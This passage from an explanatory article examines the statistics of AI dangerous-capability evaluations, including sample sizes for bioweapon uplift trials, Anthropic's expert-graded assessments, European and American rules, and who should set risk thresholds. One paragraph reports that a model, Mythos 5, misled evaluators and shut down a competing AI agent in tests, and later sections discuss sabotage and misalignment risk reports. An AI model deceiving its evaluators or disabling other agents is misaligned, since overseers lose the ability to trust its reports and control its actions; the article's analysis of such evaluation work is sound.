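Modest gains on individual tasks also multiply across a workflow. In their plan, the researchers expected AI to raise the success rates on the three core tasks by factors of 1.09, 1.46 and 1.5, and to more than double the chance of completing all three. A limit on uplift for a single task would therefore have to be stricter than a limit for the whole sequence.

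The planned increase was a forecast of what AI would do. It was not the smallest increase that would worry a biosecurity official, and Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on what that would be. Suppose officials said that a doubling would matter. From the baseline that the trial actually found, that is a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, and with 80% power the formula gives:

n = (1.645 × √(2 × 0.099 × 0.901) + 0.842 × √(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868))² / 0.066² ≈ 252

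The trial would have needed about 250 people per group to detect a doubling of the success rate, more than three times as many as it had. At the planned baseline of 18.8%, about 70 per group would have been enough. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. They suggest that future trials run larger pilots to estimate the baseline better, or give participants more time.

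### Signs of a modest benefit

The trial's other results point towards some uplift. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable because the people who kept attending may differ between the groups in ways that random assignment no longer balances. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

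Hong and colleagues then split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. For 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. This measure includes people who made progress but never finished, so it is more sensitive than counting nine successes. But getting further through a procedure is dangerous only if some of those people would eventually complete it.

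Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gives a probability for each possible size of uplift. The model allows for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It is still more informative than the non-significant main result, and it suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices a small advantage.

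The trial didn't test the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A determined attacker might use the models better, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

### Much larger gains on a computer

Models of the same generation greatly helped novices who worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices. Ten had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and typically did one task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On three of the four test sets with expert scores,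 novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they rise faster than the success rate. The ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.4. The choice of measure could decide whether a model passes. If Anthropic's scores for Opus 4 (63% against 25%) were success rates, the uplift would be 2.5 as a ratio of rates, which is below the company's lower limit, and 5.1 as a ratio of odds, which is above its upper limit.

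The contrast with the laboratory trial probably reflects the difference between answering a question and doing the work. On many of the computer tasks, AI models working alone did better than novices using them, so a participant could gain a lot by copying a correct answer. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the instructions and notice when they are wrong. The one exception in the computer study was a long design task, on which people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they think removed the advantage of having AI find it.

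Evaluators therefore can't apply a limit for written tests directly to laboratory work. To use the cheaper written tests, they need evidence of how much a given rise in scores raises practical success, and these two studies suggest that the relationship is weak for novices.

### Planning for the smallest effect of safety concern

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* applies the smallest effect that matters to these trials, as the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. It defines uplift as a ratio:

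U = performance with AI / performance without AI

The table shows how many people a trial would need for several values of U, given the 6.6% baseline from the 2026 laboratory study and a one-sided 5% error rate. The last column uses the 95% power that the paper recommends.

| Smallest uplift of concern | Success rate with AI | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
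| 1.5 times | 9.9% | about 860 | about 1,500 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | about 250 | about 440 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | about 80 | about 140 |
| 5 times | 33% | 28 | 47 |

The laboratory trial was large enough to detect a fivefold uplift but far too small to detect a doubling. Detecting a doubling with 95% power would take 880 participants, who at 156 hours each would spend about 137,000 hours in the laboratory. Researchers could manage with fewer participants by choosing tasks that more people can complete without AI, or by scoring intermediate steps.

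The ratio breaks down when nobody in the control group succeeds, because U is then infinite. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats this as a sign that AI has given people a new ability and recommends the highest level of scrutiny. But a small control group can easily have no successes by chance. If the true baseline success rate is 6.6%, a control group of ten people has a 51% chance of no successes.

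### Does a fivefold limit rest on expert judgement?

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives U ≥ 5 only as an example of a smallest effect of concern and doesn't justify it. The number matches Anthropic's upper limit, and the paper cites Anthropic's trials as a use of the ratio, but it doesn't say whether the number came from them. A researcher who copied the example into a protocol would have a sample size of 47 per group but no argument that a fourfold uplift is tolerable.

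Anthropic's limit has a better foundation, because the company started from the harm and derived the limit from an analysis of how attacks might happen. It used a probabilistic model to make its best estimates of how uplift in a test translates into real uplift. But the system card gives the two limits without the calculation behind them, so outside experts can't tell which assumptions matter or whether they would accept them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of the obstacles to an attack could help an attacker. Anthropic could still publish how much extra risk it was willing to accept.

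Other expert estimates suggest that a fivefold limit on uplift is too high. The GovAI report on bioterrorism estimated that a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates with one dangerous skill would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. From a baseline of 6.6%, that rise is a 2.5-fold uplift. Detecting it with 95% power would take about 220 people per group, and a trial with 47 per group would miss it more than half the time. GovAI's scenario involves different people and tasks from the laboratory trial, so the estimate doesn't establish 2.5 as the right limit, but it shows how a panel could derive a limit from a forecast of harm and a tolerable level of harm.

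### A worked equivalence test

When a trial finds no significant uplift, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends an equivalence test. The usual method is *two one-sided tests*, where one tests whether the true ratio is below an upper limit and the other tests whether it is above a lower limit. Researchers can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

Suppose a panel had set limits of 2 and one-half for the laboratory trial. As with the diabetes drugs, the calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio:

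log ratio = ln(0.0519 / 0.0658) = −0.236

standard error = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.651

The test against the upper limit measures how many standard errors the result is below it:

(ln 2 + 0.236) / 0.651 = 1.43, or a p-value of 0.077

The test against the lower limit is:

(ln 2 − 0.236) / 0.651 = 0.70, or a p-value of 0.24

Each value must exceed 1.645, so the trial does not establish equivalence within a factor of two. If the panel had set limits of 5 and one-fifth, the values would be 2.83 and 2.11, and the trial would pass both tests. The calculation is approximate because so few people succeeded, but the outcome clearly depends on the limits the panel chooses.

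The upper limit matters most for a safety decision, because an AI system that hinders would-be attackers is not a danger. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded with or without it, a trial would need about 360 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate, and about 640 per group for a 95% chance.

The panel could also state its limit in percentage points, as trial teams sometimes do for blood clots. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. The trial therefore rules out a 10-point rise for these models, tasks and participants, but not a doubling. If the true baseline is close to 6.6%, a doubling adds fewer than 7 successes per 100 people who try, so the panel would also need to estimate how many people might try.

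### The Mythos assessments and their graders

Anthropic first asked whether its models could help novices make known weapons. As models improved, it also began to ask whether they could help expert teams develop new ones. Its evidence on this harder question comes mostly from small groups of specialists.

In April 2026, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts work with Claude Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Anthropic would have treated 4s from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of the more dangerous capability. No expert gave a 4, and the median rating was 2.

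These levels are easier for a biologist to interpret than a fivefold ratio, and Anthropic's rule specifies how many experts must agree. But a small panel can fall short of the required share by chance. If 40% of all suitable experts would give a model a 4, there is a 23% chance that fewer than a third of a panel of 12 would do so.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists with doctorates to use the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. A single plan that was both credible and substantially improved by the model would have counted as a notable capability, but graders found none. If the model enabled one such biologist in ten to produce a plan like that, a trial of ten would still have a 35% chance of finding none. By the clean-result formula, the upper bound on the share of such biologists the model could enable is 26%.

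In a third exercise, biologists wrote a laboratory protocol that graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures per protocol, and the 10 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. The internet-only group had only six people. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. An average is an odd choice because an attacker needs only one protocol that works. If failures were scattered at random among protocols, about one in six protocols from a group averaging 1.8 would have none. Experts could instead decide what share of protocols without critical failures would be too high, and evaluators could calculate a limit from that.

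In April 2026 Anthropic defined the threshold for new weapons as significant help to well-resourced attackers, but warned that a literal reading would include ordinary gains in productivity and that it would probably revise the wording. In June it concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach this threshold either, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, because it thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help such attackers. By the time of Mythos 5.1, the definition required a model to substitute for the scarce experts a team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is clearer about the harm, but outsiders have good reason to ask for an independent check when a company redefines a threshold as its models approach it.

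The assessment of Mythos 5.1 shows how much a result can depend on one grader. Anthropic reports that two of three chemistry experts gave the model a 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median is therefore 3 and the average is 2. Each expert rated a scenario that they had developed with the model, so the 0 could reflect the model, the scenario or the expert's standards. If several experts graded the same transcripts, Anthropic could tell these explanations apart.

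In another exercise for Mythos 5.1, two teams with specialist biologists and three teams with generalists all used AI, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Anthropic took this to mean that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This is the cautious interpretation and may be correct, but five teams are too few to establish it.

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting AI developers' chemical and biological evaluations, covers much of the information readers need to weigh such results. Under it, developers should explain which threat a test relates to, what score would be concerning, who graded the answers, how well the graders agreed, and how uncertain the results are. They should also describe the people whose performance serves as the baseline and say what findings would have changed their conclusion. The first version focuses on benchmarks,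 so it needs some adaptation for uplift trials. Because it is a standard for disclosure, a developer could follow it fully while relying on three graders and a threshold that no outside expert had reviewed.

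## Laws and company policies: who decides the acceptable rate

Anthropic chose its own limits for how much a model may help with biological weapons. European rules for the most capable AI models also leave that choice to the developer, and they set no minimum number of test cases. A test case here is one item that a developer's evaluation scores, such as an answer or a participant. In a proposal on automatic braking, it is one camera image.

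### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, Koessler and colleagues quote a clause requiring that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem object that the Act doesn't define acceptable risk in numbers or give a method for checking it. They also cite legal scholars who found that developers largely certify their own systems.

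The Act's one firm number for general-purpose models is a threshold for training compute. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues recommend using such thresholds only to pick out models that need a closer look.

Developers of these models can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists four dangers that every developer must assess: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation of people. For each danger, the developer defines measurable "risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must then explain why its use of the tiers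 keeps the risk acceptable, add a safety margin, and report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office before release. The developer may express its risk estimate as a number or as a word such as "moderate" or "critical".

Sample size comes up only in the glossary. Evaluations must have "internal validity", and the glossary lists large enough samples and measurements of statistical power among the ways a developer may demonstrate it. It doesn't define "large enough". The document does give numbers elsewhere. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and describes the attackers a developer should expect as a team of about ten professionals with a budget of up to €1 million.

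The drafters had a reason not to set one sample size for every danger, since doing so would repeat the weakness of Anthropic's rule of thumb for wellbeing tests. Measurable tiers and a written justification also give the AI Office something to question. An official could ask which harm rate a clean result has ruled out and why that rate is tolerable, but the code does not require the developer to answer in advance.

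The code also sets a margin for comparing models but gives no number for it. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities must be no higher than the old model's, within a "negligible margin of error". Suppose both models answer 60% of 500 questions on dangerous biology correctly, and their errors are unrelated. At 95% confidence, the new model could still be up to about 5 percentage points better. If officials defined "negligible" as 2 points, and the two models were in fact equally capable, the developer would need about 7,400 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the new model is less than 2 points better.

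In the United States, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. It recommends that companies define their "risk tolerances", but Koessler and colleagues found little guidance in it on how to do so. Levy and Perl point out that a company has to set these tolerances before it can interpret its measurements, as the pharmacists and evaluators did at the hospital.

### A limit in words

The European code's description of weapons risks includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Suppose a developer adopts that phrase as a tier and plans a trial to test whether its model has reached that tier. In the 2026 laboratory trial, 6.6% of novices without AI completed the core tasks. From that baseline, the developer would need about 860 people per group to detect a rise to 9.9%, and 28 per group to detect a rise to 33%. Either rise could count as significant,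 so the developer could justify either sample size, although one is about thirty times the other.

A developer might also take "significantly" to mean "statistically significant", in which case what counts as dangerous would depend on the size of the trial. With 25 people per group, the success rate would have to rise from 6.6% to about 23% for the difference to be significant, while with 10,000 per group, a rise to 7.2% would be enough. A company could therefore make its model less likely to reach the tier by recruiting fewer people.

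The phrase also does not specify the baseline. Koessler and colleagues ask whether evaluators should compare a new model with a world without AI, with the company's own earlier models, or with its competitors' models. Suppose the limit is a 50% increase over the previous model, and five successive models each raise novices' success rate by 40% over the one before. Every model passes, but by the fifth the success rate is more than five times the original.

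The word "safer" raises similar problems. According to Ryan, Anthropic has acknowledged that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone designed.

Limits stated in words are still useful while little is known about the risks. An official can apply them to a danger nobody foresaw, and a developer can't tune a model to score just below them. But before evaluators can choose a sample size, someone has to translate the wording into a rate, a baseline and a group of people.

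### From a limit on harm to a limit on capability

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit that a company or regulator could set. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a regulator might require that the chance of criminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage rise by no more than a certain number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards.

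By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues observed that the companies seemed to ask mainly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without estimating how likely that was. Without that estimate, a threshold can be too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have built up its defences. It is also unclear whether the threshold is strict enough.

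They therefore recommend deriving the capability threshold from a risk threshold, as in the earlier calculation for novices making influenza virus. Analysts do this by mapping how a model's abilities could lead to the harm.

Measuring risks in a common unit lets a company compare them. If it counts expected deaths for both hacking and biology, for example, it can see whether it is tolerating ten times as much risk from one as from the other. Choosing the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

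Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to rely mainly on risk thresholds yet, because risk estimates are too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about potential attackers. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit also has an incentive to produce low estimates. Using the estimates to set a capability threshold doesn't remove that incentive, since a lower estimate leads to a looser threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to bring in outside assessors and have different people estimate each step of an attack.

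Copying a limit from another industry doesn't settle which rate is acceptable either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people, which ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. By the clean-result formula, confirming the strictest limit would take 100,000 times as much accident-free experience as confirming the loosest.

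A regulator that sets a limit also has to state which harms count toward it. American regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is nearly the same total. A developer that split a limit of 1 in 1,000 equally among ten kinds of harmful answer would have to show that each was below 1 in 10,000, and would need 29,956 clean cases for each kind instead of 2,995.

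### A public authority sets the rate

Levy and Perl want regulators to limit AI failure rates as they do for aircraft. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system has to work. Engineers then test the system and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if that bound is no higher than the authority's limit. Anyone can challenge the certificate by repeating the test against the same limit.

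Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit. Some people die in crashes at legal speeds, and society accepts those deaths in return for mobility. No engineering calculation can determine how many deaths mobility is worth, so they argue that engineers and developers shouldn't make the choice.

Their example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. The limit is one failure per billion hours of operation, divided among causes such as glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The calculation, like Wiesbrock's for driverless trains, multiplies each condition's failure rate by how often the condition occurs and adds the results. Suppose noise is always present, glare affects 5% of hours and scratches affect 1%. The authority could allow 0.4 failures per billion hours from noise, 8 per billion hours of glare and 20 per billion hours with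 a scratched lens. These contribute 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 failures per billion hours of operation, which add up to the limit.

To test the system, engineers take images in which it correctly detects a pedestrian and make many slightly altered copies of each. They record how confident the system is in its best wrong answer, fit a bell curve to those values, and use the curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake. They then average the estimates over all the images and add a margin for sampling error using *Hoeffding's inequality*, a general bound on how far an average can be from its true value. The sample it requires is:

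n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Here α is the permitted chance of error and t is the gap between the observed average and the limit. Levy and Perl say developers can use the inequality to calculate the sample size in advance for a limit of one in a billion and 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. Even if the observed failure rate is zero, t is one-billionth, so n is 4.605 divided by 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. The clean-result formula gives about 4.6 × 10⁹ images for the same limit and confidence. At a thousand images a second, the clean test would take 53 days and the Hoeffding test 73 million years.

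The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any values between 0 and 1, including ones that vary widely, so it doesn't make use of the fact that results vary very little when failures are rare. For the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000, it would require about 1.5 million cases instead of 2,995. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative and could lead developers to abandon safe systems. No developer could pass with a limit of one in a billion. A different bound would fix this without changing the rest of the proposal.

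Another problem is that the limit is a rate per hour, but the test samples images. At ten images a second, an hour contains 36,000 images, so if every misread image counted as a failure, the limit would be 1 in 36 trillion images, and a test with no failures would need about 166 trillion. That is too strict, since a car's camera records each pedestrian in many images, but somebody still has to decide how to convert the hourly rate into a rate per image. The test also starts only from images that the system classifies correctly. If the system misses 1 pedestrian in 100 in unaltered images, the average leaves out those misses.

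The bell curve is another weak point. A one-in-a-billion probability is six standard deviations from the mean, but a thousand altered copies provide almost no data beyond three. Levy and Perl report that in one check on a language model, the method estimated a reliability of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. The error of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is 1.7 million times the braking limit. The method also excludes deliberate attacks, so it couldn't certify that a chatbot resists people who want help with a weapon.

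The example contains no test results, and its limit comes from aviation, where regulators derived it from accident records. The limit is ten times stricter than the rate Lohn gives for the highest safety level in cars. At 25 miles per hour, RAND's figures for American drivers work out to about 270 deaths per billion hours. A braking system should cause only a small share of those deaths, so a strict limit may be right, but Levy and Perl don't derive it from harm on the roads. They propose public deliberation on that question and say no major jurisdiction has held it.

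### Judging a risk that the developer calls "low"

Companies can also change the limits they set for themselves. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds, drew criticism for this reason. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it a plan of action instead of a set of commitments, because the company can revise it at any time. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he reports that Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, complained that the new version abandoned promises to slow down or stop if Anthropic couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly precautions, including aggressive filtering of biology questions and a delay to Mythos. Calvin and Amodei can both be right, since a company may act cautiously without being bound to do so.

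Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and states the main conclusions in words. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low". The Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026) attributes the change to Mythos 5's behaviour in tests, where it misled evaluators and shut down a competing AI agent. Readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether the estimated risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

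The argument behind the rating combines several such words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, as "very unlikely". It adds that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that a model has this flaw and the safeguards fail is 2%. If the words mean 0.1% and 80%, it is 0.02%. Someone willing to accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 would reject the model on one reading and accept it on the other. (The chance of an actual catastrophe would be lower on both, because a misaligned model might never attempt one.)

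METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had to judge the evidence against this standard. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

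A reviewer can therefore accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. With a numerical limit, METR could have said how far the evidence fell short, for example that it supported a bound of 1% when the limit was 0.1%. Such a bound would rest largely on judgement, because no set of independent test cases measures the chance that a model has hidden aims. But reviewers who gave numbers would notice disagreements that they might miss if they both wrote "low".

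The reviewers' independence also had limits. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions before publication.

METR's other reviews deal with the risk that AI will automate research and development. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of "very low" risk. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because a model can pass a capability threshold while the risk of harm remains small. A policy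 therefore has to specify whether the capability threshold or the risk of harm determines what happens next.

### Who should decide

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, reports the views of 166 experts, out of 379 invited in September and October 2024. Between 126 and 128 of them answered each part of the question about who should set thresholds. The paper gives their average answers on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

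| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of all 98 statements in the survey, the experts disagreed most strongly with leaving thresholds to companies alone. They agreed even more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They were much less sure what form a threshold should take. Support for numerical or semi-numerical thresholds averaged 0.62, and about a third of respondents were neutral. Respondents outside the private sector tended to support basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.70), while those in the private sector were neutral (−0.08).

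Most invitees belonged to an expert network that advises the OECD, so the survey doesn't measure public opinion. Schuett and colleagues also warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The results are better evidence of what policy specialists would accept than of who should set thresholds.

The argument for letting developers decide is that they know more about their models and can act faster. They can test a model before anyone outside has seen it, they employ many of the researchers who know how to do so, and they know which safeguards are practical. They can also revise a threshold in weeks, while the FDA took more than 11 years to withdraw its heart-risk limits for diabetes drugs. But a company earns the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm, and knowing the model better doesn't remove that conflict of interest.

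Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. A democratic government answers to the people at risk, and it can impose the same limit on every company, so a cautious developer doesn't lose customers to a careless one. The FDA and the aviation authorities show that regulators can choose a number and enforce it. The practical difficulty is expertise, because a regulator that can't produce its own risk estimates has to trust those of the companies it regulates. The independent chairs who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter urged the EU to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

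People who might be poisoned, defrauded or infected have a different kind of claim to a say in the threshold, because they would suffer the injuries and it is a question of values how many injuries a useful technology is worth. The survey's respondents gave the general public the lowest score of any group that might contribute to thresholds (0.66, compared with 1.43 for academic and research institutions), and some worried that the public lacks technical knowledge. That objection is strong if officials ask people to choose between failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, but much weaker if they ask how many serious poisonings a month would be too many. Koessler and colleagues cite the US nuclear regulator's 1980s public consultation on its safety goals as a precedent.

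But none of these groups can tell what a number means without domain experts. A pharmacist knows which wrong doses put patients in intensive care and how often a colleague would catch them. Without that advice, a regulator might borrow aviation's one-in-a-billion rate, and a developer might borrow a "medium" effect size from a textbook. Experts have the authority to judge severity and make forecasts, but not to decide how much harm other people should accept.

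The four claims therefore mostly concern different parts of the decision. For the hospital's dosage system, pharmacists can define a serious error and estimate how often one reaches a patient. A regulator, after consulting patients, can decide how many injuries are too many. The developer can then work out the failure rate this implies and run the test, and an outside evaluator can check the result. The hardest disputes will be about the regulator's limit on injuries. The kind of panel the survey's respondents favoured would still need a rule for settling them, because the required sample can be many times larger if the panel adopts its members' strictest limit than if it averages their limits.
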